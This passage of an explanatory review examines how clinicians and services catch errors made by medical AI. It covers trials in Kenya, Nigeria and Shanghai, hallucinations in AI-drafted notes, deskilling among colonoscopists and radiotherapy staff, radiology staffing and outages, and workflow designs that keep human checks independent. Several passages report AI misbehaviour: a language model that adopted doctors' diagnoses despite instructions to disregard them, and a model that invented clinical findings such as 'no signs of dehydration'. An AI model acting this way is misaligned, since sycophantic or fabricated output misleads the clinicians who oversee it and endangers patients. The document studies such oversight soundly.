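Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI may have identified some of these patients as already having diabetes, which moved them out of the "at risk" group. The published counts give this little support, because the AI arm had 131 fewer patients at risk but almost the same number diagnosed with diabetes (32 compared with 33). The explanation could still hold if the diabetes counts excluded people whose diabetes was already known.

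Another possibility is that officers asked fewer questions about diabetes because they expected the software to prompt them, which would be consistent with the experiments on complacency. The result may also be due to chance, since the researchers compared about a dozen secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons. Few patients in either arm had a diabetes test, so the practical effect was probably small. But a safety net that draws attention to some problems can distract clinicians from others, and counting the errors that the alerts caught would not reveal this.

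### What a reader of notes can't see

AI Consult could help the boy with the heart defect because someone had measured his heart rate and entered it. If nobody had, the model could have flagged the missing measurement but not the abnormal pulse. In three of Penda's 12 safety reports, no review of the notes could have changed the outcome because the officer never recorded the crucial detail or the patient left early. As with the unrecorded penicillin allergy, a reviewer relying on the notes lacks any information the first clinician left out.

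The same limit applies to researchers who grade care from notes. AI Consult encouraged officers to write more, and by the end of the 2025 study a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it. A physician grading the notes can credit an officer for asking about vomiting only if the officer wrote it down. Better notes can therefore make care look better even when it hasn't changed, though they can also reflect better care, and they help the next clinician either way.

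In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards compared the health worker's two plans without being told which had involved AI.

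After the AI's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said that in 95% of visits it had helped them provide better care. However, the physicians who had seen the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in 63% of the revised ones. With AI, slightly fewer plans left out a medicine the patient needed, but the number of unhelpful tests rose.

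Other doctors, who had only the written records, reviewed the plans for 59 of these patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and a rate about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. For the same patients, the treating physicians saw a reduction of only about four points, which could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear who was right. Many of the disagreements concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The outside doctors had more advanced training and may have understood the long-term danger better, but the treating physicians may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment would not work. The researchers had also chosen the 59 patients because their ratings were unusual. Still, the gap shows that a study based on notes alone can produce much more favourable results than one that includes someone who met the patient.

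Laboratory test results were consistent with the treating physicians' assessments. After the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive, although 11% of the patients tested in the study had anaemia. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the AI had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

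Poor notes explain only part of the disappointing result. The researchers gave the model the physician's description of each patient's symptoms and signs instead of the health worker's. Its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the health worker's plan further from the physician's. The health workers did not filter out such recommendations well. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% brought their plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all its recommendations.

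The Nigerian health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans, so they may have taken less care than usual. They also had less training than Kenyan clinical officers and were seeing patients they would normally have referred to a doctor. Given these differences, the Nigerian results don't show that AI Consult improved only the written notes. But the Kenyan researchers had no second clinician examine the same patients, so they can't tell how much of the improvement was in the care itself.

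### Language models and prescriptions

Prescriptions suit a text-based reviewer better than whole consultations do, because much of the relevant information is already in writing. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested such a reviewer at a Shanghai hospital. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 past prescriptions. For each one, one pharmacist worked unaided and the other used a language model. The model ran on the hospital's own computers and received the official package insert for each drug.

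| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem prescriptions found (of 62) | 34 (55%) | 62 (100%) | 61 (98%) |
| Sound prescriptions passed (of 151) | 142 (94%) | 136 (90%) | 146 (97%) |
| Average time per prescription | 2.3 minutes | – | 1.1 minutes |

The pharmacists overrode 11 of the model's 77 alerts (14%), a far smaller share than clinicians override with older drug alerts. Ten of the 11 overrides were correct, but the pharmacists accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms.

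The study is small, and it leaves open the most important safety question, whether pharmacists still check the prescriptions that the model passes. The model flagged every problem prescription, so it left no errors for the pharmacists to catch. They worked twice as fast with its help, so they may not have checked the unflagged prescriptions properly. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists could come to rely on the alerts, and recommend regular audits of prescriptions that the model did not flag.

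The sample also contained no dangerous drug interactions, and the model had no information about allergies or kidney function. When the model had the package inserts, most of its remaining false statements were about interactions, so its perfect score may not hold for prescriptions with dangerous ones. An unusually high share of the prescriptions, 29%, had a problem. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% did, about two in three alerts would be false, which can lead to alert fatigue.

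*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reported more modest results from a harder test, which used 91 prescribing errors in made-up cases from 16 specialties. A pharmacist working with a language model was 61% accurate, better than either alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone. Both studies support using the model alongside a pharmacist rather than as a replacement, but neither tested it on live prescriptions, where the pharmacist has to persuade a doctor to change the order.

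### When the AI writes the first draft

Language models also write notes, often from a recording of the consultation. The clinician then reviews them. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan in which notes drafted by a model and checked by a clinician were better than notes written by clinicians alone, and no less accurate. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that such drafts could free health workers to see more patients.

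In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in AI-drafted notes and found that about 1.5% contained something the consultation did not support. At that rate, if the errors fell at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would include at least one. The drafts also left things out, and omissions are harder to spot because a reviewer has to remember what is missing.

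The review of the button version of AI Consult found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of responses. In one, the AI wrote that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the officer had recorded nothing about dehydration. In another, it expanded "FGC", the officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Most clinicians would notice the second mistake at once, but the first is more dangerous because it is plausible. In a drafted note, it would read like the result of an examination that nobody had done.

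If an AI-drafted note says a child was checked for dehydration when no check took place, the clinician can catch the error only by remembering the visit, and that memory fades quickly on a day with dozens of patients. Once the clinician signs the note, anyone who relies on it, including a pharmacist, a colleague at the next visit or an AI reviewer, would see a child who had been checked. A reviewing model from the same family as the one that wrote the draft may well miss the same things, and even a perfect reviewer could not tell from the text alone that the examination never took place.

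## Do people keep the skill and the staffing to catch the machine's errors?

Every arrangement described so far depends on having enough people at work who can still spot the AI's mistakes. Trials that last a year or two can't show whether hospitals will have those people in ten years. The best clues come from a few studies of what clinicians can do when the AI is off, and from the staffing decisions of hospitals that already rely on it.

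### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Deskilling is the loss of skill through lack of practice. The most discussed evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspected growths on the live video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

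In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that determined by date whether the AI was used, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

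Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. In a trial that compared only the two kinds of day, the AI would appear to have raised detection by three points, but both rates were lower than the doctors' rate before they had it. The British EDITH trial could have the same problem, because every centre uses double reading on some clinic days and AI on others. If working with AI makes readers less careful on the days without it, double reading will perform worse in the trial than it does now.

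The low rate on AI days also suggests another explanation, that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free slots for people on their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the heavier workload could itself have lowered detection. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

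*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that a real loss of skill should also have reduced the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas, but neither fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the adenoma detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not fall at all, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a drop of almost half.

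Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose one in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder explanation, that doctors leave the spotting to the AI and give more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Whether doctors lost a skill or changed a habit matters to a hospital that loses its AI, because people can correct a habit within days but may need retraining to recover a skill. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive answer.

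### Longer studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors performed after AI was permanently withdrawn. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

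| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but afterwards they were no better than before, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed, with odds of finding a polyp 7% lower after AI than before (margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher). The Polish decline of 31% in the odds is outside that range.

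Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect could fade once doctors stop using AI. A fading effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the AI, and perhaps had never relied on it. The less experienced group also had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which would normally improve their detection, so the lack of improvement could hide a loss of skill.

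A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, an arrangement closer to the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed its doctors for three years and found no decline in adenoma detection in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had been good at detecting adenomas before the AI arrived improved, and the others stayed about the same. Ordinary experience may again have hidden some loss of skill. Still, none of these longer studies showed a large, general loss of skill among experts, and at least one should have if it had occurred.

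Skills may fade more when people stop doing a task entirely. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Polish and Norwegian doctors, by contrast, still performed every colonoscopy themselves.

Radiotherapy planning is closer to the accountants' situation, because the AI drafts the whole plan. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital group that had introduced such a tool. Planning became 15% faster. By the ninth month, at least three of the dosimetrists, who design the plans, said they had become slower at working by hand. In an informal exercise, a couple of them took longer than they remembered taking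 before. Nobody had timed them beforehand, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

The researchers' direct observations are more informative. One dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. No one noticed any errors in her work. But someone who works out fewer alternatives has less to compare the AI's plan with, so is less able to tell when it is poor.

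### Skills that never form

New clinicians who have always worked with AI may never develop the skills to work without it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* calls this "never skilling" and considers it a more fundamental concern than deskilling for younger clinicians. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that deskilling shows up as a fall from earlier performance and that restoring the lost practice is a straightforward remedy. Never skilling is harder to notice because a trainee has no earlier performance to compare against, so a department may discover the gap only when the AI fails.

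The clearest experiment so far comes from software. Scientific American reports a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. However, the trial measured learning from one short task, whereas medical trainees learn from years of cases and teachers.

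Trainees may see a different mix of cases if AI removes the easy normal ones. Normal mammograms are useful training because normal breasts differ widely, and a reader learns which odd shadows are harmless by seeing many of them. *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence* notes that competence in radiotherapy depends closely on the number of cases, repetition and supervision. *Deskilling dilemma*, an opinion paper, argues that clinicians who see too few common cases early in training never develop fluent pattern recognition.

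In the Spanish AITIC trial, if nobody had read the images that the AI scored as low-risk, readers would have read images from 11,384 women instead of 31,301. About one in 47 of those women would have had a known cancer, compared with one in 124 among all the women. Trainees would see cancers more often for the same amount of reading, which is useful, but they would learn what "normal" looks like from cases that the AI scored as suspicious.

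Experienced readers would have to adjust too. People who expect more cancers tend to call more images suspicious, as the radiologists did in the Swedish experiment where half of the women had cancer. If the AI failed and readers went back to the ordinary mix of images, they might recall too many healthy women until they readjusted. But *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggests that spending most of the day on normal images may lead radiologists to miss abnormalities, in which case filtering would help them. Both are reasonable guesses, so a service that filters its images would need to measure the effect.

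Trainees can also learn from AI. In a trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 trainees learned to assess breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with a computer aid scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two experiments with medical students. In one, students who trained with AI on 100 cases got better at recognising hip fractures. In the other, students trained on only 15 cases, and AI made no significant difference to how well they read chest X-rays.

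Teaching software could also supply the missing normal images by giving trainees old mammograms with known outcomes. But hospitals would have to pay for the hours trainees spend on them, whereas trainees now get much of their practice from work that needs doing anyway. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to clinical AI until they are competent without it. That would protect their independent judgement, but in Norway it was the less experienced doctors whose patients benefited from the AI.

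### How the rota gets smaller

Capio Sankt Göran, a Stockholm hospital, replaced one of its two mammogram readers with AI in June 2023. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that its radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. The overtime and the queues ended, and staff could spend more time on women with a diagnosis. The hospital also reports a 12% rise in cancers detected and a 26% fall in recalls. These before-and-after figures come from the department itself and do not include interval cancers.

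The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI since November 2021 to decide which mammograms get one reader and which get two. According to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, about 70% now get one, and radiologists can use the time saved for high-risk screening and follow-up tests.

Neither account mentions job losses, but a rota can shrink without them. The saving in readings helps justify buying the AI, so managers assign the freed hours to clinics and biopsies. When a reader retires, the service can manage without a replacement. With fewer readings to do, it also has less reason to train new readers. None of these decisions is careless, but after several years nobody has time to resume the second readings.

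Managers may quickly notice the apparent surplus of staff. In the radiotherapy study, one clinician said that administrators had questioned whether the department needed two physicists on each shift. The clinician defended the second post with records of colleagues catching problems the AI could not detect. Without such records, a check that rarely finds anything looks like an unnecessary expense.

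In England, the minimum of 5,000 cases a year for each reader could speed this up. Warren and colleagues report that readers in the London arbitration study averaged 6,000. Kelly and colleagues estimate that replacing the second reader would cut ordinary readings by 46%. That would leave the average reader with about 3,200, and extra arbitrations would make up only part of the difference. A service would then have to give the work to fewer readers, unless the NHS lowered its minimum and accepted that each reader practises less.

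The strongest reply is that many services already can't find two readers. Nicholls cites a census showing that Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. Sweden had only about 105 breast radiologists in 2021, judging by the membership of their professional society (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024, *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*). In the United States, one study found that academic radiologists' workload rose by 60% between 2008 and 2020. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* adds that the number of new trainees has not kept up.

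Suppose a service screens 62,000 women a year, roughly as many as the Stockholm hospital. Reading every woman's images twice takes 124,000 readings, which requires 21 people doing 6,000 each. With 29% fewer people, the service can do about 88,000 readings, enough to read every woman's images once but only 42% of them twice. Without AI, the remaining women must wait or rely on a single unaided reader. If the service used AI as the Swedish MASAI trial did, with one reader for most women and two for the 12% at highest risk, it would need about 69,000 readings and could screen everyone on time.

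For a service in that position, removing second readings is hard to criticise, since it already couldn't provide them all. The AI would also leave it with time for 19,000 more readings. If the service spends all of that time on other work, patients benefit now but it has no spare capacity. Some of the Swedish breast radiologists would rather keep two human readers and add the AI, which avoids the problem but doesn't ease the shortage.

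### The first day without the AI

In May 2021, criminals attacked the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health system, with software that locked its files. The organisation switched off all its computer systems to stop the attack from spreading. Hospital staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and scans, and went back to pen and paper. After six days the attackers released a key to unlock the files, but according to a review by the consultancy PwC, decrypting every server took until late September.

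In a failure on that scale, radiologists may have no images to read, so losing the AI makes little difference at first. It matters more when the images return with a backlog. It matters most when only the AI fails, because women keep arriving for their mammograms. This could happen if a supplier's server goes down or a hospital disconnects the supplier after a cyberattack. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that clinicians who suddenly lose AI support may perform worse than they did before they had it.

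If the service with 62,000 women a year lost its AI second reader, it would need about 250 more human readings every working day. The table assumes 30 to 60 seconds per reading. The 30-second figure is the German PRAIM study's median for cases with neither a "normal" tag nor a high AI score.

| Time without AI | Additional readings | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 250 | 2 to 4 hours |
| Two weeks | 2,500 | 21 to 42 hours |
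| Four months | 21,000 | 175 to 350 hours |
| One year | 62,000 | 520 to 1,030 hours |

The first day is therefore manageable if someone qualified can leave a clinic for an afternoon. The service can also hold the results until a second person reads the images, because a delay of several days rarely matters in screening. Sending out results after a single reading would be riskier. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women and the second reader contributes 12% of them, as in the Dutch data, the service would miss about one more cancer every seven working days. An emergency department that relies on AI to check scans for brain haemorrhages can't hold its results, so it needs someone on call from the first hour.

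If a service that uses AI for triage loses the AI's scores, it doesn't know which women need two readers. To be safe, it would have to read everyone's images twice. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists did 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it in groups of similar size, according to Health Imaging's *AI reduces radiologists’ mammography screen-reading workload by 44%*. A service staffed for the workload with AI would have to do about 80% more readings without it.

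Neighbouring hospitals could lend readers, unless they use the same product and lose it on the same day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide within hours and disrupted hospitals in several countries.

A manufacturer or regulator could also withdraw a product permanently. The service would then have to buy another and set its threshold on local images, which could take months. Meanwhile, it would need ten more readers, each doing 6,000 readings a year. If it had moved its former readers to other work, it could call them back, though patients would wait longer for biopsies and clinics. If it had let their posts lapse, it could not replace them in time, because specialist training in radiology takes five years in Britain. The remaining readers would have twice the work, perhaps after years of rarely reading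 without AI.

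## How can the work be arranged so that human and AI checks stay independent?

A hospital can keep all its skilled readers and still lose much of their protection if the AI leads them to make the same mistakes it does. The hospital can partly control this by deciding when readers see the AI's output, which readers see it, and what happens when they disagree. Most of these choices take time or lead people to reject some of the AI's correct findings. The hospital also needs to notice quickly when readers stop checking, because interval cancers take years to appear.

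### Deciding before seeing the AI

If a reader has to record a decision before seeing any of the AI's output, the AI can't influence that decision, and the reader has to search the whole image to make it.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could then revise them. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who decided first. On the findings with the clearest right answers, those who decided first were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (94% compared with 96%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66% compared with 62%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%.

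The method's weakness is that people rarely change their minds after seeing the AI's advice. The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 decisions, which is about 5% of the decisions where they and the AI disagreed. Some of the advice they ignored was correct. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

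A larger experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), asked 199 members of the public to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from photographs of meals. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. When the suggestion was wrong, these extra steps reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who got the right answer from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% right, so the extra steps recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three steps worked about equally well. The more people liked and trusted the system they used, the worse they tended to do, so staff satisfaction may be a poor guide to which design is safest.

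Such hurdles don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three hurdles failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that hurdles made automation bias worse in some studies.

Conti, Capetti and colleagues report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that in the Swedish MASAI trial, the best trial of AI in screening, radiologists read the images first without the AI's marks and then with them. This is a weaker safeguard than having radiologists record a decision before they see the marks, because a busy reader can hurry through the first look.

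Patients may prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read descriptions of consultations were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, unless the doctors had made an independent assessment first.

### AI first or doctor first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), the language model trial mentioned at the start, compared the two orders directly. The researchers gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points.

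On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Among doctors who answered first, scores on these decisions improved in 52 cases after they saw the model's opinion and worsened in 12. The AI-first group also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds versus 688), although that difference could be due to chance.

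These results don't show which order is safer. The model alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so any order that moved doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's advice, a test that would have shown how much an independent first answer helps when the model is wrong.

The trial also found that doctors' answers influenced the model. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had answered first. The model was sometimes swayed even though it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. The software should therefore give the model the facts of the case and hold back the doctor's conclusion until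 the model has answered. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also suggests recording both opinions before either side sees the other's, but presents this as an untested idea.

### What each reader sees

A service with two readers can show the AI's output to only one of them, so that a wrong result misleads at most one person. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, seeing the AI's output lowered readers' detection of the cancers the AI had missed from 71% to 39%. If two readers missed cancers independently at those rates, both would miss 37% of these cancers when both saw the output, 18% when only one did and 8% when neither did. Real readers find the same cancers hard, so the benefit of showing the output to only one reader would be smaller.

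When only one of the two readers has AI, the other works without its help, which leads to more disagreements for someone to settle. Many radiologists would not choose this arrangement. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, 14 of 17 radiologists wanted the first reader to have AI and 12 wanted the second reader to have it, so at least nine wanted both to have it.

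A "normal" label is the riskiest result to show early. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. For four X-rays that showed cancer, the supposed AI result was "normal". The radiologists failed to recommend a further scan for 2.7% of these when they read them without an AI result, and for 33% when they saw the false label. Four X-rays are too few for a precise estimate, but the effect was large.

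Hiding the label gives up much of the time saving. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists through 18,680 chest X-rays, with AI available for two months and hidden for two. When the AI found nothing abnormal, they took 10.8 seconds with its result and 13.1 seconds without it. When it found an abnormality, seeing the result made no difference to their speed. A service that marks only suspicious images would also have to hide its marks until the reader has decided, because readers will take an unmarked image to be normal.

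When the AI does report a finding, it should show where it is. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by drawing a box around the suspicious area in one session. When boxes were in use, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had called normal, compared with 33% without boxes, even though those images had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, leaving radiologists more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

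A box also makes a false alarm quick to check. This matters because, in research summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced blind reliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. But a box can't help when the AI reports nothing.

### When people and the AI disagree

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that arbitration can't correct a mistake the AI and the human readers share. The study suggests choosing the AI's threshold to suit the people it works with. Readers who rarely flag anything may benefit from an AI that flags a lot, while a service with too many false alarms may need a stricter threshold.

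Arbitrators should also know which opinion came from the AI, since Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers corrected more errors when they knew the source. But this knowledge may make arbitrators too dismissive of the AI, like those in London who rejected most of its additional findings.

Reminding doctors of their responsibility when they disagree with the AI may help. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 Chinese doctors diagnose ten written cases before seeing advice from GPT-5.2. Doctors who received these reminders were right 72% of the time, compared with 59% for doctors who received none. Telling doctors that they bore full responsibility made no difference. Telling them that they shared it equally with the AI's developers made their confidence a significantly worse guide to whether they were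 right. Each group had only 24 doctors, and the gain could have come from accepting good advice more often rather than from resisting bad advice.

When AI and human readers disagree, another test can be used instead of another opinion on the same image. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a simulation in which women with a high AI score but two normal human readings would get an additional scan, such as an MRI. No one would then have to judge something that may not be visible on the mammogram. An MRI of the whole breast could also find a tumour that the AI had marked in the wrong place.

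The number of tests depends on how selective the AI is. If every AI finding that the London arbitrators overruled had led to a test, about 5% of the women would have needed one. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists or the consensus conference rejected alerts for 0.65% of women. At that rate, a service that screens 62,000 women a year would do about 400 additional tests. If one in 26 of the women tested had cancer, as among the overruled findings in London, the tests could find about 15 cancers, provided the cancers showed up on them. Most of the women tested would be healthy. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different AI systems.

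### Signs that readers have stopped checking

The quickest signal is how often people disagree with the AI. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends recording every override for audit. A screening service could count how many images the AI labelled normal but its readers sent to a consensus conference. At PRAIM's rate of 5.2%, a service with 35,000 AI-normal images a year would expect to send about 150 of them to conference each month, so it could notice a 25% drop within a month or two.

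Readers who rarely disagree with the AI aren't necessarily careless, because disagreement also falls when the AI improves. Keeping the record can also affect behaviour. In Bernstein's experiment, when the AI wrongly called an X-ray abnormal, radiologists were more likely to agree if they believed its result would stay in the patient's file (86%) than if they believed it would be deleted (80.5%).

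A more direct but slower measure is the share of cancers with low AI scores that readers find. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores included 107 cancers that readers found and 625 that appeared between screens. Many of the 625 were probably invisible at screening, so that number alone is weak evidence of how well the readers performed. A rise in the number from one year to the next would be more informative.

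Services can also hold regular sessions without AI, as the chest X-ray study did for two months. So that patients still benefit from the AI, the software can withhold its findings until the reader has finished, then send any strong ones to an arbitrator. The service should also compare the results with the readers' performance before they had AI, because detection can fall in sessions with AI as well as those without, as it did among the Polish colonoscopy doctors.

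Requiring a minimum number of unaided readings a year would keep readers in practice, though there isn't yet enough evidence to set the number. A thousand readings would include about eight cancers. If readers always decide before they see the AI's output, every reading counts towards the minimum and no extra readings are needed. A staffing floor, or minimum number of qualified readers, ensures that someone can take over if the AI fails.

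### Why re-reading a sample finds so little

A service that lets AI clear low-risk images might try to check it by having a radiologist read a random sample of them. In the AI group of PRAIM, readers found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 images tagged as normal, according to Eisemann and colleagues. Out of 100,000 such images, a 2% sample is 2,000 images, and the expected number of cancers is:

2,000 × 0.13 ÷ 1,000 = 0.26

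About three times out of four, the radiologist would find no cancer in the sample. If the AI missed three times as many cancers, the sample would contain no detectable cancer almost half the time. Finding ten cancers would take about 77,000 readings, and even ten would leave the true rate uncertain by a factor of about two. A service with 35,000 AI-normal images a year would need more than two years to do that many readings, even if it re-read every image. If one person had already read the images and caught some of the cancers, the sample would contain even fewer.

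The software might also change before the count was complete. During the 20 months of PRAIM, the company updated its software ten times and the AI models three times.

The rate depends on the product and its threshold. It was about 0.15 per 1,000 in the Norwegian study. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports 0.6 per 1,000 among images that an American product rated low-risk, so finding ten cancers would take about 17,000 readings. In England, a national sample of about 7% or 8% of AI-normal images would yield ten cancers a year, but it would require pooling services that may use different products.

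### Planted cancers

Airport security has a similar problem, because real bombs are too rare to show whether staff would notice one. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that a screener who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

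The planted weapons may also keep people alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss more targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, because they look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. The tests also give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* To limit fatigue, the European Union restricts screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how performance changes over a session.

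A screening service could do the same with old mammograms of women who turned out to have cancer. Every planted image would contain a cancer, compared with about one in 7,700 in a random sample of AI-normal images. Without planted images, someone who reads 3,000 AI-normal images a year would come across a detectable cancer about once every two and a half years.

The service should plant cancers that its AI scores as normal, because sensitivity falls much further on these and the fall can be detected with fewer cases. In the worked example of 1,000 cancers, overall sensitivity fell from 75% to 70%. To detect that fall four times out of five, a service would need about 1,250 ordinary cancers read with AI and 1,250 read without it. Sensitivity on the cancers the AI had missed fell from 58% to 31%, and detecting that fall equally reliably would take about 50 such cancers in each condition.

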